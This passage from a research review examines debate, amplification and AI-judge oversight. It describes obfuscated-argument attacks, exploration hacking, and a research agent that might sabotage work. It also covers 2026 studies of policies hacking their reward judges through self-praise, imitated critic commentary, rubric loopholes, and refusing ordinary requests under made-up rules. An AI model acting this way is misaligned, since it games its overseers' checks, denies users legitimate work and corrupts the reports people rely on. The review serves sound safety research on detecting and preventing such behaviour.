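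One of their examples is counting the prime numbers up to some large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge checks. This takes about 30 rounds for a range of a billion numbers. Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

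The theorem assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge never errs on the final statement. This leaves no judge error for a policy to exploit, so the theorem doesn't show whether debate prevents judge hacking. Irving and colleagues hope that there is a threshold of judge quality above which only the debaters' ability matters, but they say that whether people are above it is an empirical question.

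Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits with an error-prone judge. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. Two players, one assigned to be honest and one to lie, then took turns choosing the pixels, using a search algorithm with full access to the judge. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, so debate removed many of the judge's errors. The lies that succeeded were concentrated on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules kept the honest player from exposing these lies. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not prove that a stroke of the 8 was missing.

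The argument also requires the players to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may be able to lie without being caught. Both have to be trying to win, since two models that cooperate can fool the judge together. Training also has to stabilize. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to practice on, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. Finally, no real system plays optimally, so debate needs nearly optimal play to be nearly honest. Irving and colleagues call this a hope that is far from a solid argument.

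### Arguments with flaws nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the "obfuscated arguments problem," which they encountered when testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the bad one.

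Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody had managed to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and is therefore prime. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and nearly every claim the judge might check is true. Real cases are harder to spot. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method in which the debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that would probably be true if the answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After enough repetitions, some of the subclaims will be false, and together they can support almost any conclusion.

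Honest arguments can look the same as dishonest ones, with many steps that all have to hold. If one step in a thousand is flawed, checking a single step at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive many flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified with such arguments.

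Obfuscation is a serious problem for the view that debate makes other defenses unnecessary, but the usual defenses don't help much with it. The judge can be right about every step it examines and still reward a false conclusion. A panel of judges or a retrained judge would examine the same steps and reach the same verdict. A KL penalty would help only if obfuscated arguments were much less likely than honest ones under the starting model, which is doubtful because the two resemble each other.

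*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), gives protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

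*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes the second player's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She earns reward if Bob's next estimates contradict his last one in the direction she predicted. In the final round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

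Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither player can tell which it is. Bob can give each subclaim a 10 percent chance of being false while still holding that exactly one is false and that her conclusion therefore fails. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way one level down, he will be off by about 1 point. Alice earns very little because she cannot point to a mistake in his probabilities. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to guess where the flaw was, and would usually have lost.

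Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can secure a certain minimum reward against any estimator, provided that she can answer her own subclaims and that her argument is stable. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator that caps her average reward at roughly that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly, using a limited amount of extra computation. Lying therefore earns less reward than honesty on average, although the reward in a single debate is only a noisy sign of who was right.

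An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot change its conclusion much. The number ρ measures this. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped, the conclusion flips with a probability of at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. The number of debates needed to give training a useful signal is proportional to ρ raised to the number of levels. With five levels, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and a hundred thousand when ρ is 10. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct, which is safe but makes the method useless for that question.

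The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability. The corrected theorem still falls well short of a guarantee for real training. The bound on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q) with the number of subclaims q, a factor of 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but gives developers no way to train one. The proof also assumes that the human judgment in the final round is correct. The protocol addresses flaws that neither debater can find, but it does not make the judge any harder to fool.

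### What a safety case would have to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They do not think a strong argument of this kind is possible yet, and they describe what is missing. Their case depends on several assumptions about training and judging:

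- Training reaches an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. Developers can see returns diminishing, but gradient descent may have stopped at a poor local solution, and a good one may take too long to find.
- The debaters explore. A model could avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. Nobody knows how to rule this out. One suggested test is to keep training Bob against an unchanged Alice and see whether her reward drops.
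- The judge has little systematic error. Random mistakes should average out over training, but biases will not. Because a model would simulate the human judges, both the people and the simulation have to be accurate, and the simulating model must not collude with the agent.
- The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, and most of the relevant questions have stable ones.

The first two assumptions are in tension with the older defenses. The guarantee for debate applies at equilibrium, so developers have to keep training until the debaters can find no more reward. A KL penalty and early stopping both work by preventing that, so they would keep the debaters from reaching the honest equilibrium even if the judge were sound. But if the judge is flawed, training to equilibrium leads the debaters to exploit its flaws, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration may not help if the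 reward is bad. Developers would therefore need to know how good the judge is before deciding how strong a penalty to use.

Buhl and colleagues deal with the remaining errors by continuing to train the agent during deployment, and by deploying it only where a few mistakes can't do much harm. In their example, the agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection. The datacenter runs for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper and is then reset. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth when the agent makes a hundred times as many.

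This is the best theoretical reason to think that exploitable errors are tolerable. But the square-root result assumes a perfect objective. Retraining against the same judge keeps the policy from drifting, but corrects only the mistakes that judge can detect. To correct the judge's own errors, developers need new judgments from a more trusted source, as when they retrain a reward model. Buhl and colleagues suppose that every error left after retraining does the worst damage it could, and argue that the setting can tolerate it. Their argument fails where a single mistake could be disastrous.

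### Whether delegation shrinks or spreads an overseer's errors

Amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, works only if people can find the right subquestions. Irving and colleagues note that in debate, an opponent trained to win chooses what to examine, whereas in basic amplification a model trained on human examples does. Basic amplification therefore assumes that it is harder to lie than to ask the question that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues suggest addressing this weakness by training the questioner to look for inconsistencies in the answers. Barnes and Christiano believe that obfuscated arguments may limit amplification as much as debate, since a tree of subquestions can also contain a flaw that nobody can find.

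The chance of a wrong final answer also rises as the tree grows. Suppose an overseer splits a question into three parts, splits each part again, and so on for four levels, which makes 121 questions. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong and any wrong answer spoils the result, the final answer is wrong about 70 percent of the time. Asking three copies of the assistant each question and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.03 percent per question and less than 4 percent for the final answer.

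Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each with a destructive impulse on one day in a million. He thinks a group could probably reduce that to one day in a billion, because a large group is very unlikely to contain two copies with the impulse at once. He also warns that some situations could cause trouble for many copies at the same time.

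Voting makes those situations worse. If a question misleads each copy 60 percent of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65 percent of the time. Such questions may be rare in ordinary use, but training a policy against the overseer rewards finding them. Making them harder to find is a separate problem, which Christiano calls security amplification. Delegation might help, because an assistant that sees only a small piece of an answer is harder to manipulate than one that reads the whole. But each delegated piece is another place where an attack could succeed, and the overseer can also divide the question badly. For delegation to make the overseer safe against a strong optimizer, each round would have to multiply the difficulty of finding a harmful input, and no one has proved that it does.

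### The dispute over fixed evaluators

Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit flaws in any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add a safeguard to training. They base this on their experiments, in which every policy trained alone against an AI judge learned to hack it, and they propose debate as that safeguard. The hypothesis does not hold for every imperfect evaluator, since small independent errors do no harm in the toy model. It is plausible for AI judges because their errors probably depend on the content of the answer, so a policy can learn which content produces them.

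However, the judge in these debates is also fixed, and the critic has the advantage of seeing the answer before writing its message. If the hypothesis is right, the critic should hack the judge too, and it did before Kenton and colleagues capped the length of its messages. They accept some bias toward the critic because it forces the policy to produce answers that survive even unfair attacks, and they discard the critic after training. But a judge that sides with the critic too often also rejects correct answers, and if the bias is strong enough, the policy can no longer learn from the verdicts which answers are better.

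In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI expects worst-case performance to keep lagging behind average performance as models become more capable. Safety researchers had often assumed that such models would become robust without special effort. If FAR.AI is right, using a stronger judge or adding a critic changes which errors a policy can exploit but still leaves some to exploit. This supports keeping some defense outside the evaluator, but it doesn't show which one.

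Researchers also disagree about how much harm results when a model exploits flaws in its reward. Some think the main harm is that the model becomes less useful. They expect earlier and weaker models to exploit the same kinds of flaws in visible and less harmful ways, which would give developers time to react. Others think a model rewarded for exploiting flaws may learn a more general habit of cheating or deceiving its overseers, though they are unsure how strong this effect is. Kenton and colleagues give this as their main reason for wanting debate. In their example, a coding agent that earns reward by altering its tests might come to act as if the ends justify the means in other work too.

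Defenses that keep a model from finding flaws in the judge are more valuable if exploiting those flaws also changes how the model behaves elsewhere, because improving the judge later may not undo what the model has already learned. If exploitation only makes the model less useful, developers can still fix the problem after noticing it late by improving the judge and training again.

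## Training runs rewarded by a single AI judge

A language model judge has some advantages over the reward models in the label-based experiments. It can follow written instructions, reason before it scores an answer, and take into account a warning about manipulation. Its scores usually have an upper limit, which rules out failures from heavy-tailed errors. These advantages did not prevent failure in Kenton and colleagues' baseline runs, where no opponent or critic checked the answers. Other experiments from 2026 show in more detail how such failures develop and which defenses do not stop them.

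### Judges that imitate a stronger model

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the design of Gao and colleagues but used language-model judges in place of reward models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to everyday user requests from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation), and then to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

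The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The KL penalty was off by default, and each policy had a single fixed judge. The only defense in every run was in the judge's instructions, which marked where the answer began and ended and told the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers added this warning because policies in preliminary runs had produced such answers.

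With judges that answered immediately, training followed the label-era pattern. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and declined later, much as it had with larger reward models for Gao and colleagues. But larger judges only delayed the hacking, since even the policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge were hacking it severely by the end.

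To test whether a KL penalty would help, the researchers retrained one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in much the same way at every weight. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a penalty did not improve the gold score. However, the researchers tested only one judge and one policy, with weights no higher than 0.1. Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 to keep a policy from overoptimizing a single reward model, though weights are not comparable across experiments with different reward scales. A stronger penalty might have prevented the hacking, but probably by preventing much of the learning too.

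The gold scores of policies trained with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply instead of collapsing. The researchers read more than a hundred outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had begun refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on the habits of successful people. It cited a made-up rule against the requests, then added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target this trick.

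It also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In the creative writing section, the Llama policy, which has 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline about 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 85 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it won only 39 percent of the time. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, won 91 percent of the time on creative writing and 86 percent on the technical prompts. Its answers included invented requirements that GPT-4.1 treated as the user's own.

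### What a stronger model can certify

The runs with distilled judges are the most successful in the study by gold score. An experimenter who plotted the curves without reading the outputs would conclude that a good enough judge prevents overoptimization.

A comparison within the study suggests why the gold judge failed to detect the hacking. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, using the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning. Policies trained with these judges hacked them in the ordinary way, and the gold scores fell. The researchers take this as a sign that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective. It may also mean that a distilled judge inherits the gold judge's blind spots, so the same tricks work on both. A judge trained only on scores would make more mistakes of its own, which the gold judge can detect. If so,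 distillation hid the hacking from the gold judge without making it less common.

In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the gold judge, which helps explain an apparent conflict between the results. Judges that answered immediately did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge also answered immediately, while judges that reasoned did better when the gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons. These results may reflect errors shared with the gold judge more than the value of reasoning.

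A stronger model can therefore serve as a gold standard only for errors it does not share with the training judge. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with evaluators trained on the same preference data. A falling gold score is good evidence of hacking, but a rising one is weak evidence that there is none, especially late in training, when the policy has had time to search for shared errors. The surest checks, such as comparing outputs with a known correct answer or having a person read a sample of them, do not rely on another model. In this case reading was enough, because the trick was obvious to a human.

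### Wrong credits under a rubric

A rubric breaks the judge's task into small questions, which should make it harder for a policy to get a high score through persuasion alone. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had its own weighted criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the training judge credited. The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with GRPO for five passes through the data. Training included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, but the judge was a single fixed model.

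The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues' gold judge. They checked both against a panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

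Rising rewards can come from better answers or from the judge's mistakes, and usually come from both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Suppose a policy gains credit for four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the first and at least one member accepts each of the others, the rate is 5/10, or 50 percent. Because the panel must be unanimous, the measure tends to undercount exploitation.

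With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By late in training, the panel judged that most of what the policy was newly getting credit for was missing from its responses. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that larger policies did not overoptimize sooner.

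The wrong credits, more than 53,000 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.
- It credited a claim that the answer had merely implied.
- It accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. So the policies increasingly produced the kinds of answers that judges already tended to overrate, rather than discovering an unusual trick as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did. A panel of such judges would also work poorly because they err in such similar ways.

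The damage to true performance was modest. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. This is overoptimization, but not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, because even the weak-judge policy finished well above the untrained model. The KL penalty may have softened the decline, but its effect is unknown because every run included it.

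### A stopping signal that needs no outside judge

Using three frontier models to find the right point for early stopping is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample answers, which are usually much better than those it gives without the rubric. They then calculate how likely the policy is to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap is the log-probability without the rubric minus the log-probability with it, averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token is typically 20 percent less likely without the rubric, the gap is log 0.8, or about −0.22. The gap closes toward zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it.

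In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's reward, and then leveled off or fell. The training reward kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so it did not show that the panel's reward had peaked. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, while choosing it by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

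This result is useful because it removes the most obvious objection to early stopping on tasks without ground truth. But the differences involved were small, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. The method also requires the policy to write good answers when given the rubric, which it may not be able to do on tasks at the edge of its ability. A more basic limit is that relying on the gap assumes the rubric fully describes a good answer.

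### Right credits for an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked their panel of three models to compare the policies' answers without a rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 percent without it.

On the separate ratings, which ran from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics in effect encouraged this, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than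 9 percent depended on the answer being correct or on leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 28 to 43 percent for the first kind and fell from 52 to 50 percent for the second.

The vacation question from earlier shows how a flaw in the rubric differs from a judge's mistake. Suppose the rubric includes the criterion "states which travel documents the traveler needs." If an answer says only to "check your documents" and the judge marks the criterion as met, that is the judge's error, and a better judge would correct it. Now suppose the answer lists the right documents and meets every other criterion, but runs to six pages and recommends a ferry that does not exist. If no criterion mentions false claims or padding, even a perfect judge would give it full marks, because the fault is in the rubric.

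A stronger judge, a panel of judges or a judge retrained on its mistakes can reduce judge error, but none of these helps with an incomplete rubric unless somebody also changes the criteria the judge applies. The self-internalization gap doesn't help with an incomplete rubric either, since in the strong-judge runs it kept closing through the final checkpoint even as the panel's overall ratings of the answers fell. A KL penalty or an early stop can limit the damage from both faults, but setting them correctly would require a gold reward that measures what the rubric leaves out. Better AI judging does not remove this mismatch between what the labels reward and what people want, which Gao and colleagues set aside.

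A stronger judge reduced the problem. In medicine, the overall rating, which came from GPT-5.4 alone, fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6 percent of its comparisons with the untrained model.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because some of the preference for the untrained model may come from the judges' instructions. In the comparisons without a rubric, judges were told to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. No physician compared the answers, and the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is a correlation. On HealthBench, where negative criteria make up more of the weight, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That is consistent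 with the rubrics' emphasis causing the decline, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. A direct test would change only the rubric.

### Planted biases

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checked only for a particular feature and added 0.5 if the answer had it. The policy trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the first judge's score separately as the gold reward. In a small check, this score differed from human ratings by 0.095 on average.

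The researchers tried four features: certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise in the answer, and a rigid format. They tested each on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions, for a total of eight runs. The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers describe the training objective as including a KL penalty but do not give its weight.

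The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the total had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had also become common among top-scoring answers. The earliest hacking began at step 68, with a warm closing phrase in medical answers. Hacking through self-praise began at step 460 in medicine and step 478 in instruction following. Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percent over the next hundred steps. The exception was the rigid format, which the policy managed only 66 percent of the time even when directly asked for it.

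The delay seems to depend on whether the feature already goes along with good answers. In the first 60 steps, successful medical answers were about as likely as unsuccessful ones to have the warm closing, but the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Rewarding good answers therefore does nothing to suppress the warm closing, but it discourages self-praise until the policy happens to receive the bonus often enough. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. If it holds, the biases a policy exploits first will be the hardest to notice, because they look like part of a good answer.

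Some planted biases hurt performance much more than others. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose to only 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with a bonus for a warm closing, and it fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The self-praising policy trained on instructions also fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following. A developer who watched only Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, would have missed this decline, because the policy scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model.

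Wang and colleagues knew when hacking had started, so they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an AI agent that compares a policy's outputs across training steps, guesses what trick the policy is using, and narrows down when it appeared. The agent could see the total score but not its two components. Over the six hacked runs, its best version's estimates were off from the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps, mostly in the rigid-format run, where hacking set in gradually. General-purpose coding agents with the same data were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at each sampled step in isolation, detected nothing in three of the six runs.

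Developers could use a detector like this to learn when to stop, or what to correct in the judge, for about five cents per run. However, all six test runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted biases also left visible marks in the text, and a policy that gradually became less accurate while sounding just as good would be harder to catch. The 0.5 bonus was much larger than most natural biases are likely to be.

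### Agreement on a fixed test set

Developers usually choose a judge by measuring how often it agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed set of answers. The judges in Liu and colleagues' study show that this agreement can be a poor predictor of how training turns out. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
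|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate answer | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, immediate answer, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that policies hacked in the ordinary way. The two judges with 4 billion parameters differed in agreement by less than a point, but their policies' gold scores rose with one judge and fell with the other.

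*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that language-model judges of mathematics answers were more accurate than simple matching rules in static tests but more vulnerable to hacking during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on a popular benchmark predicted the trained policy's performance much less well than its accuracy on prompts like those used in training. Choosing better test prompts therefore helps, but a test's usefulness also depends on the answers being judged, which change during training.

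A judge can also produce a weak policy without being hacked. GRPO learns from differences among answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns very little when the judge gives them all nearly the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge had strong accuracy on a fixed set but gave almost constant rewards within each group of answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge preserved more of the differences and produced a better policy.

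The rest of the explanation is that a fixed test weights a judge's errors by how often they occur in the test, whereas training weights them by how often the policy can exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges of mathematics sometimes accept, such as a stray symbol or a bare assertion of correctness. For each kind, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produces it by the rate at which the judge accepts it. They scaled this product to the number of answers per training step and called the result exposure.

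Suppose a policy produces 256 answers per step. If one kind of worthless answer appears once in a thousand answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about 0.23 times per step. If another kind appears once in fifty answers and the judge accepts it only 40 percent of the time, the policy is rewarded for it about 2 times per step. The second kind is more likely to come to dominate the policy's answers, although the first reflects a worse flaw in the judge.

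The researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges, with no KL penalty. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The researchers also tested how well different measures distinguished exploited flaws from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, and the judge's accuracy scored 0.379. In one pair of judges, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge was a fine-tuned version of the other. It was right more often on ordinary answers but far more likely to accept certain empty ones.

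The unaltered policy produced the worthless answers in only 19 of nearly 175,000 samples and exploited none of them in 300 training steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to teach it to produce them first. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy will find when several are within reach, but not how often any are within reach. The policy also exploited flaws only on hard problems, where it had few correct answers to learn from and a worthless answer the judge accepted was often the only rewarded answer in its group.

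Some judges stay reliable throughout a run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small policy trained against a judge whose stated confidence closely matched how often the answers were correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers the policy gave in each run, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs had three times as many answers, so a longer run might have ended differently. Still, the result shows that a policy trained against a fixed judge does not always hack it. Checking the judge on the policy's own answers as they change is also more informative than a fixed test.

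Older defenses may do little to stop a policy from exploiting the judge's flaws. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first flaw a policy exploited, the policy moved on to another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. A KL penalty may not help much either, because the flaws a policy finds first are likely to be close to what it already does. If a policy starts out giving a certain kind of worthless answer 2 percent of the time and ends up giving only that kind, its divergence from the starting policy is only log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

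## Training runs rewarded through debate, critics or task decomposition

Kenton and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether debate prevents overoptimization. They compared training through debate with training against the same judge without debate, and with training on the correct answers.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half for training and half for validation. The judge solved about 67 percent of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model graded a stronger one for most of the run. The researchers chose this gap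 because they expect developers to use each generation of models to train the next.

Each debate has two turns. The policy first acts as the solver and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. It then acts as the critic, reads the problem and the solution, and writes an objection. In both roles it can reason before writing, but neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning. The judge reads everything else and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The solver chooses its own answer, so it can win by being right, whereas some earlier projects assigned debaters a side and often made them defend a wrong answer.

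The algorithm randomly picks either the solver's turn or the critic's turn to train, samples several versions of it, and continues each one to a verdict. It then updates the policy using the rewards those versions received. About half of each batch therefore trains the policy to solve problems, and the rest trains it to criticize solutions.

Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of this. If 75 percent of the solver's answers are right and the judge accepts 90 percent of answers regardless of whether they are right, its verdicts are correct 70 percent of the time but don't help identify which answers to trust. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, as in this example, and −1 when every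 verdict is wrong. They defined reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training.

### Accuracy that held after its peak

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the coefficient fell, and accuracy on the validation problems peaked early, then declined. The policy learned to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of solutions included such commentary by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

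With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed near that level. The solver still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks seen in the judge-only runs.

Peak validation accuracy was 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent with the verifiable reward, which uses the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the verifiable reward. That share is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues ran the verifiable reward only once. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher, the share would be 37 percent, and if it had peaked one point lower, the share would be 57 percent. They ran debate four times and the judge alone three times. They put the probability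 that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

The change in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. The 72.6 percent comes from the best step of each judge-only run, which the researchers could locate only because they had the correct answers, so it is effectively the result of judge-only training with perfect early stopping. Debate did slightly better than that, and because its accuracy held, a developer without the answers could have stopped almost anywhere on the plateau and lost little accuracy.

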